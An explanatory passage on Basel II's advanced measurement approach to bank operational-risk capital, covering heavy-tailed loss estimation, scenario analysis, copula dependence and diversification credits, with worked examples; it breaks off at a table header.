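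The conditions for the deduction addressed ways a policy might fail when the bank needed it. The insurer needed a claims-paying rating of at least A. It had to give at least 90 days' notice before cancelling, and it could not refuse to pay merely because the bank had failed or a supervisor had intervened, although it could exclude fines. A bank could not count a policy from an insurer in its own group unless an independent company ultimately bore the risk. The bank also had to reduce the deduction as a policy approached its end date, to zero for the last 90 days, and to allow for the possibility that the insurer would dispute a claim.

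### Why the Committee left the method open

The Basel Committee was still discussing the design of the charge with the industry when it published its consultation paper *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk* (2001). Basel II then let each bank choose its units, distributions, weights and correlations, subject to approval. The announcement of the 2011 AMA guidelines repeated the expectation that banks' methods would mature and converge towards a narrower range over time.

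The Basel Committee also wanted the models to improve how banks managed risk. A bank had to use its model in everyday management and be able to divide the capital among its business lines in a way that encouraged each to reduce its losses. For example, if a payments department's share of the capital fell after it fixed a faulty control, its managers would have a financial reason to fix others.

Banks also had a more direct incentive. Shevchenko and Peters write that people expected the AMA to require less capital than the standardised approach, and that some regulators limited the reduction, for example to 25%. Under that limit, a bank that would have needed €1 billion under the standardised approach had to hold at least €750 million, even if its model produced a lower figure. A reduction of this size could matter, because in 2012 the major Australian banks each held roughly A$1.8–2.5 billion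 against operational risk, or 8–10% of their total capital.

Supervisors were supposed to prevent banks from abusing this freedom. They monitored each model for a period before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement, and they or external auditors had to be able to examine its specifications and parameters. But it was easier for supervisors to check whether a bank had justified and documented its choices than whether those choices were correct. By 2013 major banks in most parts of the world had received approval for models based on the loss distribution approach, but Shevchenko and Peters still listed how to combine internal losses, external losses and scenarios among the unresolved problems.

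## Estimating a one-in-a-thousand-year loss from a few years of data

Basel II required banks to estimate the loss they should exceed once in a thousand years from as little as five years of their own records. Simulating more years does not make up for the missing data, so the capital figure depends on how well the severity distribution describes losses far larger than any the bank has suffered.

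### One loss instead of a year's total

A shortcut shows how far the bank has to extrapolate. A terrible year could consist of many fairly large losses or of one enormous loss. With heavy-tailed losses, the single enormous loss is much more likely. The chance that the year's total, $Z$, exceeds some very large amount $z$ is then almost the same as the chance that one loss exceeds it alone. If a bank has λ losses a year on average and $X$ is the size of one of them,

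$$\Pr(Z>z)\approx\lambda\,\Pr(X>z)$$

At the 99.9% loss quantile, the left-hand side is 0.001. Dividing both sides by λ gives

$$\Pr(X>z)\approx\frac{0.001}{\lambda}$$

The yearly quantile is therefore roughly the severity quantile at 1 − 0.001/λ. This is the single-loss approximation, which *Understanding Operational Risk Capital Approximations* (2013) reviews along with second-order refinements.

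A bank with ten losses a year needs to estimate the 99.99% severity quantile, or the one-in-10,000 loss. Shevchenko and Peters calculate how many past losses the bank would have to rank to find it, if losses are lognormal with σ equal to 2. They count an estimate as accurate to 10% if two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance) come to 10% of the quantile. Estimating even the one-in-1,000 loss that accurately takes 140,986 records. With 1,000 records, two standard errors come to 118% of the quantile. The one-in-10,000 loss takes about a million records, which the bank would need 100,000 years to collect. Even the largest industry databases had fewer, so a bank had to assume a mathematical shape for the tail and extend it beyond the data.

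### A bank with 250 losses

An imaginary bank with 25 losses a year above €20,000 and ten years of records has data on 250 losses. Its capital figure is roughly the one-in-25,000 loss, since 0.001/25 is 0.00004. The bank would need a hundred times as many records to expect to have seen one loss that large.

Suppose the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the simplest heavy-tailed pattern. The probability that a loss exceeds $x$ is

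$$\Pr(X>x)=\left(\frac{20{,}000}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where α is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. The index is the inverse of ξ in the generalised Pareto distribution, so an index of 1 corresponds to a ξ of 1. Setting the probability to one in 25,000 and solving for $x$ gives a capital figure of €20,000 × 25,000^(1/α).

| Share of losses that exceed the amount | Index 1.12 | Index 1.00 | Index 0.88 |
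|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | €37,000 | €40,000 | €44,000 |
| One in 10 | €156,000 | €200,000 | €274,000 |
| One in 250 | €2.8 million | €5 million | €10.6 million |
| One in 25,000 | €170 million | €500 million | €2 billion |

The three versions are hard to tell apart in the middle of the distribution, where the bank has most of its data, but the highest estimate of the one-in-25,000 loss is about 12 times the lowest.

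The bank could easily arrive at any of these figures by chance. The standard error of an index α estimated from $n$ Pareto losses is about α/√n, or 0.06 when α is 1 and there are 250 losses. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true index. So if the true index is 1 and the right figure is €500 million, the bank could calculate anything from €170 million to €2 billion, depending on which losses occurred in those ten years. This assumes that it has recorded every loss correctly and chosen the right kind of distribution. Getting within 10% of the right figure would take about 41,000 losses, or more than 1,600 years of records.

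The errors are also lopsided. An index that is 0.12 too high lowers the figure by €330 million, while one that is 0.12 too low raises it by €1.5 billion. Across many such banks, the average figure would be too high, even though about half the banks would hold too little.

Real losses make this harder, because they usually follow a Pareto pattern only in the tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a standard method, the Hill estimator, which calculates the index from the largest losses alone. A rough rule is to use the top 1% to 5% of the data. For the imaginary bank, 5% is about 12 losses, and the standard error rises to about 0.29. One standard error either way then gives capital figures from about €100 million to almost €9 billion.

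The bank could lower its threshold to include more losses, but those losses might not follow the tail's pattern. *Multivariate Estimation for Operational Risk with Judicious Use of Extreme Value Theory* (El-Gamal, Inanoglu and Stengel, 2006) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. A lower threshold can reduce the estimate's variance but may also bias it.

One new loss can also change the capital figure a lot. Suppose the bank's 250 losses give an index of exactly 1, and it then loses another €50 million. If it refits the distribution to all 251 losses, the index falls to about 0.97 and the capital figure rises from €500 million to about €660 million, an increase of more than three times the new loss. *Bank capital for operational risk: A tale of fragility and instability* attributes this sensitivity to fat tails and poor data.

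### Losses without a finite average

At an index of 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average. With an index of 1, losses between €40,000 and €80,000 are half as common as those between €20,000 and €40,000 but twice as large, so both groups add the same amount to the average. Each further doubling of the range adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit. A bank that tracked its average loss would see it settle for a while and then jump when a new record loss arrived, however many years of data it collected.

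Chen and Wang accept that no bank can lose an infinite amount, since the world contains only so much money, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They warn that putting an upper limit on losses may give varying or misleading results. For example, the imaginary bank's capital figure is €2 billion with an index of 0.88 and no limit. The figure drops to a little over €1 billion if its modellers assume that no single loss can exceed €1 billion, but stays at about €2 billion if they set the limit at €10 billion. Whoever chooses the limit can get little guidance from the loss records, which contain nothing near that size.

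The 99.9% loss quantile is always finite. A supervisor might also want to know the expected shortfall, which is a bank's average loss in the years that exceed the quantile, but this can be infinite. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) estimated ξ at 0.82 for one business line and 1.02 for another. Expected shortfall is finite only when ξ is below 1, so it exists for the first line but not for the second. A simulation will still produce a number for the second, because any finite list of losses has an average, but that number will not converge as the simulation gets longer.

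One substitute, which is always finite, is the median loss in the years beyond the quantile. At the 99.9% level, this is the 99.95% quantile, or about €1 billion for the imaginary bank with an index of 1. But the bank was already struggling to estimate the 99.9% quantile, and a year beyond the 99.95% quantile is twice as rare.

### What researchers found in banks' losses

Moscadelli (2004) proposed using median shortfall in *The modelling of operational risk*, a Bank of Italy working paper. He analysed more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks, which the Basel Committee's risk management group had begun collecting in 2002. Chen and Wang report that his tail indices for the eight business lines ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six were below 1, but only two significantly so at the 95% confidence level. For the other four, even the pooled records of 89 banks were not enough to establish whether the average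 loss was finite.

Chen and Wang cite similar tails elsewhere, with indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risk and about 0.65 for frauds detected in companies. If the imaginary bank's losses had an index of 0.65, the single-loss approximation would set its capital at about €117 billion. A bank with only 25 recorded losses a year could not plausibly raise that much, so the formula can fit the recorded losses and still give an unusable requirement.

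*Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006; LDA stands for loss distribution approach) uses examples and simulations to discuss the problems such heavy tails create for the AMA, both in estimating the tail and in the effects of diversification. If a single unit has an infinite average loss, so does the whole bank, however many ordinary units it has. At very high quantiles, the unit with the heaviest tail dominates the total.

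In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry (2006) examined how much the capital estimate depended on the choice of severity distribution. They used the American regulators' 2004 survey of 23 institutions but kept only the seven that had reported at least 1,000 losses. The median institution among the other 16 had reported fewer than 200. For each of the seven, they fitted a range of distributions, simulated a million years of losses and compared the resulting 99.9% quantile with the institution's assets.

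Statistical tests ruled out the exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions for virtually every institution. Several heavier-tailed distributions passed the tests for most institutions, but some of these gave capital figures above 100% of the institution's assets. Dutta and Perry had particular trouble with the method of fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest losses. It fitted the data from most institutions but gave a reasonable capital figure for only two of the seven, and those two figures were very sensitive to the threshold above which losses were included. Five of the seven had told regulators that they used some version of this method.

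The g-and-h distribution, which reshapes a bell curve using one parameter for its lopsidedness and another for the weight of its tails, did better. It fitted the data from all seven institutions and gave a median capital figure of 0.79% of assets. Dutta and Perry concluded that operational losses were regular enough for banks to model, and they hoped regulators could develop a benchmark model while leaving banks free to choose their own.

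This is the best evidence here in the models' favour, but part of it rests on a judgement about what a plausible answer is. Dutta and Perry counted a figure as meaningful if it was below 3% of assets, and they say that a limit of 10% would not have changed their conclusions. This test can reasonably reject a model that requires more capital than the bank has assets, but it cannot show whether the right figure is 0.5% of assets or 2%, a difference that matters a great deal to a bank. Dutta and Perry also sampled directly from past losses, which gave consistent figures too, but they warned that this method would understate capital if a bank's records contained too few extreme losses.

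El-Gamal and colleagues had a similar experience with one bank from the same survey. The capital figure was unacceptably low without a separate model for extreme losses, and unacceptably high when they used one for every event type. They preferred to use such a model only where the data required it, and to remove obvious outliers and assess them through scenarios instead. This gave a more acceptable figure, but experts would then have to judge the rarest and largest losses.

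Cope, Mignola and colleagues (2009), in *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the internal and external data then available. In a 2010 talk on the same question, *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, Mignola called many of the problems "insurmountable" and suggested changing the rules.

### Using other banks' losses

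The most natural remedy is to pool data. If 100 banks exactly like the imaginary one shared their records, they would have 25,000 losses. The standard error of the index would fall to about 0.006, and the range of likely capital figures would narrow from €170 million–€2 billion to about €440–570 million. The pool would probably also contain a loss or two close to the size the bank needs to estimate.

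Pooling losses from different banks works only if the losses all come from the same distribution. A loss caused by a rogue trader at an investment bank is weak evidence about the risks of a savings bank with no trading floor. But if the savings bank leaves out such losses because they seem irrelevant, it has fewer records and may discard the kind of event it has failed to imagine.

A bank must also decide how to adjust other banks' losses for size. Suppose a bank with ten times its revenue loses €100 million in a failed computer upgrade. The smaller bank could enter the full €100 million, assuming the same failure would cost it just as much. It could divide by ten and enter €10 million. Or it could assume that losses grow more slowly than revenue, divide by the square root of ten, and enter about €32 million. Torresetti and Nordio warn in *Scaling operational loss data and its systemic risk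 implications* that using external data without any scaling could distort capital requirements, and could endanger the whole banking system if many banks rely on the same shared data.

Pooled data also contain the faults in each bank's records. In the 2004 survey, only ten of the 23 institutions said their data were fully comprehensive. Dutta and Perry found that the first few years of records typically contained far fewer losses than later years, and that early systems may have caught large losses more reliably than small ones. A distribution fitted to such records would make large losses look too common. This problem is worse in public databases, one of which contains only publicly reported losses above $1 million. The missing records of collapsed companies have the opposite effect, making large losses look too rare.

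Even perfect records from 100 banks would contain less information than the calculation suggests, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of losses only if those losses are independent. Many British banks sold payment protection insurance in the same years, under the same regulator, and paid compensation after the same change in legal and public attitudes, so their losses were closer to one large event than to dozens of independent ones.

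### Asking experts

Scenario analysis uses estimates from people who know the business, so it doesn't need a long record. But a small change in their estimates can change the capital figure as much as sampling error does. Suppose the imaginary bank asks its managers how often to expect a loss above €50 million, then chooses the Pareto index that matches their answer.

| Managers expect a loss above €50 million | Implied tail index | Capital figure |
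|---|---|---|
| Once every 40 years | 0.88 | €1.9 billion |
| Once every 100 years | 1.00 | €500 million |
| Once every 200 years | 1.09 | €220 million |

The bank has almost no way to check the three answers, because few managers have worked at one bank for even 40 years, and ten years without such a loss would be unsurprising under any of them. A manager who has just been through a scandal may say 40 years, and one whose department will have to bear part of the capital has a reason to say 200. Asking several managers would average out their individual errors but not a bias they share.

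Experts may know that a new product resembles one that led to lawsuits elsewhere, or that one employee can approve very large payments alone. This knowledge can help the bank decide which losses are possible and which controls to fix, but it is much less help in distinguishing a loss expected once in 100 years from one expected once in 200.

### Merging units of measure

A bank with too few losses in each unit could pool the losses from several units. Dutta and Perry fitted one distribution to all of an institution's losses as well as separate ones to each business line and event type. El-Gamal and colleagues left physical damage and system failures out of their analysis because they had so few records of either.

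Merging can hide the losses that matter most. Suppose that 225 of the imaginary bank's 250 losses are card frauds with a tail index of 2, and 25 are lawsuits with an index of 0.8. The lawsuits dominate the extreme tail, and the correct capital figure is about €350 million. If the bank fits a single Pareto distribution to all 250 losses, the numerous frauds raise the estimated index to about 1.74, and the capital figure is only about €7 million.

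Keeping the units apart does not make the estimate reliable, because the bank then has only 25 lawsuits from which to estimate their index, with a standard error of 0.16. Changing the index by one standard error either way gives capital figures from about €70 million to €4 billion. Merging the units gives a much steadier figure, but in this case it is about one-fiftieth of what it should be.

### Better estimators

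Some defenders of the models argued that the problem was partly how banks fitted their distributions. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the recorded losses most probable, and one extreme loss can change those parameters a lot. *Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) cites earlier work on the "hazards" of this method and the "promise" of robust statistics. A robust estimator limits the influence of any one record. If the €50 million loss in the earlier example were a typing error, such an estimator could keep the capital figure close to €500 million, where it would otherwise rise to €660 million.

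But a robust estimator can't reduce the sampling error in the main example. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, 0.06 is about the smallest standard error that any unbiased method can achieve with 250 losses. A robust method usually has a slightly larger standard error in exchange for protection against bad records. It also partly discounts genuine disasters along with typing errors, whereas the Federal Reserve called extreme losses typically the most relevant data for modelling operational risk.

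Bayesian methods can reduce the error by adding information from outside the bank's records. The reduction depends on how much that information adds. The Bayesian estimate did better in the early years of Shevchenko and Peters's 25-year test, but that test concerned the number of losses, which is much easier to estimate than the tail. For the tail, suppose industry data give the imaginary bank a prior estimate of the index that is as informative as 750 of its own losses. The bank then has the equivalent of 1,000 losses, which halves the standard error to about 0.03. If the prior is centred on the true index of 1, the range of likely capital figures narrows from €170 million–€2 billion to about €280 million–€950 million.

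That is an improvement, although the top of the range is still more than three times the bottom. The improvement also depends on the prior being right. If the industry's index is 0.9 and the bank's is 1, the prior pulls the bank's estimate down to about 0.93 and its capital figure up to about €1.1 billion. The bank would then report a range of roughly €580 million to €2.4 billion, which excludes the correct figure of €500 million.

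## Adding up losses that may occur together

A bank could not calculate its overall 99.9% loss quantile from the loss distributions of its units of measure alone, even if it knew each distribution exactly. It would also need to know how often a very bad year for lawsuits coincides with a very bad year for fraud or system failures. Basel II's default rule let a bank avoid estimating this by adding its units' separate quantiles, but a bank that wanted a diversification credit had to estimate it.

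### Independence, correlation and tail dependence

Losses in two units are independent if knowing one unit's total for the year does not help predict the other's. Correlation measures how closely two totals follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. Independent losses have a correlation of zero, but a bank that measures a correlation near zero can't conclude that its losses are independent.

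Suppose fraud losses and system-failure losses are independent in ordinary years, but about once a century a cyberattack causes enormous losses of both kinds. There is a 90% chance that ten years of records contain no such attack. A bank with those records could easily measure a correlation close to zero, even though its worst year for fraud will probably also be its worst year for system failures.

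Tail dependence describes only the extreme years. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the yearly totals of two units, and $Q_1(q)$ and $Q_2(q)$ are their quantiles at level $q$, the coefficient of tail dependence is

$$\chi=\lim_{q\to 1}\Pr\big(Z_2>Q_2(q)\,\big|\,Z_1>Q_1(q)\big)$$

Tail dependence is the chance that the second unit has an extreme year when the first one does, as the definition of "extreme" becomes ever stricter. It is 0 for independent losses and 1 for losses whose worst years always coincide.

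### What a copula does

Banks usually modelled dependence with a copula, a rule for matching one loss category's good and bad years with another's. Suppose a bank has simulated 1,000,000 yearly totals for fraud and 1,000,000 for lawsuits, and has ranked each list by size. The lists show how much the bank could lose in each category, but not which totals occur in the same year. If the bank pairs the totals at random, the categories are independent. If it pairs them in order of size, largest with largest, they are perfectly dependent. Other copulas pair the ranks in other ways, but no copula changes the totals in either list.

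In symbols, if $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two units' own distributions and $C$ is the copula, the probability that fraud losses are at most $y_1$ and lawsuit losses are at most $y_2$ is

$$F(y_1,y_2)=C\big(F_1(y_1),F_2(y_2)\big)$$

*Dynamic operational risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009) cites a 1959 theorem by the mathematician Abe Sklar, which shows that any joint distribution of losses can be split into the distribution of each loss and a copula that describes their dependence. If the losses are continuous, the copula is unique. A bank could therefore model each unit's losses first and choose the dependence between them afterwards.

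To use a Gaussian copula, the computer draws two numbers from correlated bell curves and uses their ranks to pick the two yearly totals. For a t-copula, it draws the same two numbers but divides both by a third random number. When this divisor is close to zero, both results become extreme. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how much the divisor varies. With many degrees of freedom, it hardly varies, and the t-copula is almost the same as the Gaussian.

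The table shows how much this matters when the bell curves have a correlation of 0.5. For each level of rarity, it gives the chance that lawsuits have an equally rare year if fraud has one.

| Rarity of the year | Independent | Gaussian copula | t-copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| One in 100 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

The two copulas give fairly similar results for moderately bad years, but at the 99.9% level that determines capital, the losses coincide about five times as often under the t-copula. For even rarer losses, the chance that one unit has such a loss given that the other does falls towards zero under the Gaussian copula and settles at about 25% under the t-copula. The bank can't choose between them by waiting for evidence, because both units would exceed their 99.9% quantiles in the same year only about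 once in 18,000 years under the Gaussian copula and once in 3,800 years under the t-copula.

### Three units that can each lose €100 million

A hypothetical bank has three units, each of which loses either nothing or €100 million in a year. A unit's 99.9% loss quantile is zero if its chance of losing nothing is at least 99.9%, and €100 million otherwise.

Suppose first that each unit has a 0.2% chance of a loss. Each has only a 99.8% chance of losing nothing, so its own quantile is €100 million, and the three quantiles add up to €300 million. If the losses are independent, the bank has about a 0.6% chance of at least one loss but only about a 0.0012% chance of two or more. The quantile of its total loss is therefore €100 million, and the diversification credit is €200 million. If the losses always coincide, the bank has a 0.2% chance of losing €300 million, so the quantile of its total is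 €300 million. Adding the separate quantiles is therefore correct if the losses always coincide and cautious if they are independent.

Now lower each unit's chance of a loss to 0.08%. Each unit has a 99.92% chance of losing nothing, so its quantile is zero, and so is the sum of the three. But if the losses are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.9992^3\approx 0.24\%$$

The bank has only a 99.76% chance of losing nothing, so the quantile of its total loss is €100 million. A regulator who added the separate quantiles would require no capital, although the bank should expect to lose €100 million about once in 417 years.

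Adding quantiles is therefore not always cautious. In the 0.08% example, independent losses require more capital than losses that always coincide. If all three always occur together, the bank loses €300 million once in 1,250 years, which is too rare to affect the 99.9% quantile. If they are independent, the bank has three chances a year of losing €100 million, which together are likely enough to raise the quantile.

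### The same failure with very heavy tails

Very heavy tails have the same effect, even though a bank's losses are not all-or-nothing. Suppose three independent units have the same Pareto tail, and each has a 99.9% loss quantile of €100 million. A very large total usually comes from a very large loss in one unit, and having three units makes such a loss about three times as likely. To keep the chance of a larger total loss at one in 1,000, the bank must prepare for a loss that a single unit would exceed only once in 3,000 years.

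That loss is 3^(1/α) times the one-in-1,000-year loss, where α is the tail index, so the total's quantile is roughly €100 million × 3^(1/α).

| Tail index (α) | Sum of separate quantiles | Quantile of the independent total | Diversification credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €300 million | €173 million | €127 million |
| 1 | €300 million | €300 million | None |
| 0.8 | €300 million | €395 million | −€95 million |

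If the tail index of losses is below 1, as Moscadelli estimated for most business lines, the bank needs more capital than the sum of the figures for each line. Peters and colleagues note that modelling dependence can therefore, in principle, raise a bank's capital figure.

### Bounds for unknown dependence

A cautious supervisor might ask for the highest quantile that any form of dependence could produce. In the 0.08% example, this is €200 million, which is more than either independence or perfect dependence gives. Suppose that losses always hit exactly two units at once, and that each of the three possible pairs has a 0.04% chance of being hit. Each unit belongs to two pairs, so it still has a 0.08% chance of a loss, but the bank now has a 0.12% chance of losing €200 million, which makes that its quantile. The quantile can't be higher, because a €300 million loss would require all three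 units to lose money at once, and the chance of that can't exceed 0.08%.

So a bank that knows each unit's loss distribution exactly, but nothing about how the units' losses depend on each other, can say only that its quantile is between zero and €200 million. In the 0.2% example, the range is €100 million to €300 million.

In *Bounds for Functions of Dependent Risks* (2006), Embrechts and Puccetti derived an upper limit on the quantile of a sum of any number of risks whose dependence is unknown. Their limit was tighter than the one researchers had generally used. A bank that uses such a limit does not have to choose a copula, but the limit can be much higher than the bank's actual quantile. The method also takes each unit's distribution as given, so it does not reduce the large errors in estimating the tails.

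### The case for low correlation

Banks had good reason to object to adding quantiles, because a bank's worst fraud, worst lawsuit and worst flood seem unlikely to occur in the same year. Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon (2004), in *The Correlation Problem in Operational Risk*, also point out a perverse incentive. A bank that divides its losses more finely to measure them better has more quantiles to add and may need more capital.

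All three worked in risk management at the French bank Crédit Agricole. Banks had too little data to measure correlations directly, so the three calculated how high the correlation could be in a standard loss distribution model. The model assumes that the sizes of individual losses are independent, so two units' totals can be correlated only through the number of losses. Internal and external fraud might both be frequent in a recession, for example. But a unit's total for the year also depends on whether one of its losses is huge, which the model treats as a matter of chance, separate for each unit.

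If loss sizes are lognormal with widths σ₁ and σ₂, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of losses, the correlation between the yearly totals is

$$\operatorname{cor}(Z_1,Z_2)=\operatorname{cor}(N_1,N_2)\times e^{-(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}$$

Even if the numbers of losses are perfectly correlated, the totals have a correlation of only 10.5% when both widths are 1.5, and 1.8% when both are 2. Frachot and colleagues report a maximum below 4% for the loss data of Crédit Lyonnais, a bank in the same group. They say all the widths in that data were above 1.5, but the formula gives a correlation below 4% only if they were typically about 1.8 or more.

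They also tried a model in which losses tend to be larger in years when there are more of them. The average correlation between units was still no more than 8%, and the highest for any pair was 18% under assumptions they considered acceptable. They recommended using a single correlation of at most 5–10% for every pair of units, in a simple formula:

$$K=EL+\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}\,(K_i-EL_i)(K_j-EL_j)}$$

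$K$ is the bank's capital, $EL$ is its expected loss, $K_i$ and $EL_i$ are the same quantities for unit $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between units $i$ and $j$ (1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same unit). If three units each have an unexpected loss of €100 million, adding the losses gives €300 million. With a correlation of 5% between units, the total is €182 million, a credit of 39%. With a correlation of 50%, it is €245 million, a credit of 18%.

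This argument shows only that a standard model can't produce high correlations. Real losses may still be highly correlated. The model excludes the possibility that would worry a supervisor most, that something makes losses larger in several units at once. Frachot and colleagues ruled this out because, if the size of each fraud depended on the size of each lawsuit, the sizes of different frauds would also depend on one another, and the model assumes that they don't. But this contradiction is as much a reason to doubt the model as to doubt the dependence.

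Another weakness of the capital formula is that it works for bell curves but not for very heavy tails. With three independent units and a tail index of 0.8, it gives €173 million of unexpected loss, while the true quantile is closer to €395 million. Correlation is undefined for a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or below, because the variance is infinite.

Frachot and colleagues also calculate that if two units are independent, adding their quantiles protects the bank at a 99.9999% level, or in all but one year in a million. But one in a million is the chance that both units exceed their own quantiles in the same year, and one unit's loss can exceed the combined capital by itself. With two independent units and a tail index of 1, that would happen about once in 1,000 years, so adding the quantiles would give the bank no extra protection.

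### Why supervisors distrusted low correlations

In its 2014 guidance, the Federal Reserve warned that a low measured correlation can mislead because a bank has so few very large losses, and that ordinary correlation is a poor measure of dependence among them. It considered Gaussian copulas and t-copulas with many degrees of freedom inappropriate because both imply that extreme losses are practically independent.

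The Federal Reserve also told banks not to assume that every pair of units has the same correlation, as Frachot and colleagues had recommended. Clauss, Xu and colleagues observe in *Random matrix theory applied to correlations in operational risk* that researchers often summarised correlations by their average, which was low. A bank with ten units has 45 pairs. If its two largest units have a correlation of 0.9 and every other pair has none, the average is 0.02, but that one correlation could determine most of the capital figure. Where a bank couldn't measure individual correlations with any confidence, the Federal Reserve wanted it to analyse groups of units together.

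Banks also had to set negative correlations to zero unless they had compelling support for them. Otherwise, a bank that happened to have few lawsuits in its worst fraud years could have treated the two risks as offsetting each other.

The underlying problem is that banks have few yearly totals. Even for bell-curve data, a measured correlation of zero over ten years is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. Banks often used monthly or daily losses to get more observations. But if a system failure in January leads to lawsuits in October, the connection appears in yearly totals but not in monthly ones. The Federal Reserve said models should allow at least a year for such effects. Brown and Ly (2023), in *Estimating the correlation between operational risk loss categories over different time horizons*, fitted a model to averages from a group of institutions and found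 that the choice of time window could significantly change capital requirements.

Another approach is to model the causes of dependence. Peters and colleagues argue that changes in politics, law, the economy and technology affect many units at once, much as one advance in AI might raise both biological and cyber risk. In their model, the expected number and typical size of losses in each unit vary from year to year, and the bank can link these variations across units. If courts become more generous to claimants, for example, several kinds of lawsuit can become more expensive in the same year. The model therefore allows for dependence between loss sizes, which Frachot and colleagues had excluded.

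Modelling a common cause can also reduce the number of quantities to estimate. With 56 units there are 1,540 pairs, each with its own correlation. If a single common cause explains all the dependence between units, the bank needs only one number per unit, for how strongly the unit is connected to that cause. But the bank often can't observe the cause directly, and has to decide which units it affects. Peters and colleagues tested their method on simulated losses and left tests on real data for later work.

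Operational losses can also coincide with losses from other risks. A bank may discover a trader's hidden bets only after a market crash has made them ruinous, when it is already losing money on its authorised investments. *Operational risk dependencies*, a paper by Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues in a working party of British actuaries, considers such links between operational risk and market, credit and insurance risk. It also uses simulations to examine how much the diversification credit depends on the choice of dependence model.

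### How large the credit could be

The best-documented estimate comes from a case study of a large European bank. *Basel II and Operational Risk* (Chapelle, Crama and colleagues, 2004) is an early version of the study, and *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk in the Financial Sector* (Chapelle, Crama and colleagues, 2007) is the revised one. The revised study used 5,000 losses, divided into four units of measure by business line (asset management or retail banking) and event type (client and product failures or execution errors). To protect the bank's identity, the researchers multiplied every loss by the same undisclosed number, so only the proportions between the results are meaningful.

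The simulation used a simple copula in which the units move in perfect step in some years and independently in the rest. The data suggested that the two business lines move in perfect step in only 4.2% of years.

| Assumption about dependence | Capital figure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect dependence (add the units) | 16.2 million | – |
| Measured dependence between business lines, perfect dependence within each | 12.2 million | 25% |
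| Measured dependence among all four units | 9.0 million | 44% |
| Independence | 7.7 million | 53% |

In their text, Chapelle and colleagues put the reduction at about 30% and compare it with 38% and slightly over 40% in two earlier studies. Their text may differ from the table because the starting figure is inconsistent. The quantile and expected loss they report for perfect dependence imply capital of 17.5 million instead of 16.2 million, and the smallest reduction from 17.5 million is 31%.

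The model saved this bank capital only if the credit was applied. Basel II's standardised approach would have required 14.3 million. The model required 13% more than that if the bank added its four units' figures together, but 37% less if it used the measured dependence among them. A bank in this position had a strong incentive to argue for low dependence.

These reductions also depend on how the simulation handled the largest losses. The fitted tails for all four units had ξ above 1, which implies an infinite average loss. For execution errors in asset management, ξ was 1.416 and about 64 losses a year fell in the tail. The single-loss approximation gives a 99.9% quantile of about 4.5 billion, whereas Chapelle and colleagues report 6.9 million. Their simulation evidently left out losses as large as the fitted tails imply. If it had included them, the bank would have received no reduction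 even with independent units, because the quantile of the total loss would have been slightly above the sum of the units' quantiles.

Public data gave a much smaller credit. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* used publicly reported losses from commercial and retail banking around the world. The yearly totals for the two business lines had an estimated correlation of 0.76, and the combined quantile was about 2% below the sum of the separate ones. Both tails were very heavy, which by itself tends to keep the credit small. The correlation may also be higher than in a single bank's records, because individual banks' good and bad luck partly cancels out in worldwide totals, while a recession or a change in the law affects many banks at once.

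The same study then replaced the extreme part of its t-copula with one that made very large losses coincide more often. The 99.9% quantile, which sets the required capital, hardly changed, so a supervisor who looked only at that figure would not have noticed that the 99.95% quantile had risen by about 13%.

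## Why banks' models disagreed and regulators withdrew them

A bank using the AMA could usually defend several choices of units, distributions, weights and dependence, and its capital figure depended heavily on which it picked. When the Basel Committee asked banks what they had chosen, their answers differed widely.

### The 2008 survey

The Committee sent out its questionnaire in May 2008 and published the results, including counts of how banks dated their legal losses, in July 2009. Participation was voluntary. The 42 AMA banks that answered either already had approval for their models or were considered serious candidates by their supervisors. Twenty were in Europe (a group that included South Africa), ten in North America, seven in Japan and five in Australia.

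Banks varied widely in how many units of measure they divided their losses into. One bank used a single unit for all its losses, eighteen used 2 to 20, twelve used 21 to 100, six used 101 to 500, and four used more than 1,000, including two with over 3,000. The Basel Committee suspected that "modeller's preferences" explained the variation as much as differences in risk did. In 2006, it had found that most banks justified their choice only by how much data they had.

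The number of units also affects how a model treats dependence, because models usually assume that losses within a unit are independent. A bank with one unit therefore treats nearly all its losses as independent, which tends to lower its capital. A bank that divides the same losses into 100 units and adds their quantiles assumes that all 100 units have their worst year at the same time. Neither bank has estimated dependence, but their assumptions are at opposite ends of the usual range.

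Twelve of the 42 banks did not model dependence, including six of the seven in Japan. Seventeen based their estimates at least partly on expert judgement, and 15 used their own loss data. Fifteen used a Gaussian copula, which makes extreme losses in different units almost independent, and only four used a t-copula.

Banks mostly agreed on how to model the number of losses, with 39 of the 42 using a Poisson distribution, but they agreed much less on how to model the size. Thirteen banks fitted one distribution to losses of every size, 12 joined one distribution for ordinary losses to another for the tail, eight modelled frequent small losses separately from rare large ones, and the rest used other approaches. For the tail, 13 banks used the generalised Pareto distribution, the most common choice, while others used the lognormal, gamma or Weibull. Only one bank reported using the g-and-h distribution,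 which Dutta and Perry had found the most successful.

The four inputs also had very different weights. The table shows the median share of the capital figure that came from each of the three main inputs. Each median covers only the banks that used that input directly in the calculation, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

| Region | Bank's own losses | Other banks' losses | Scenarios |
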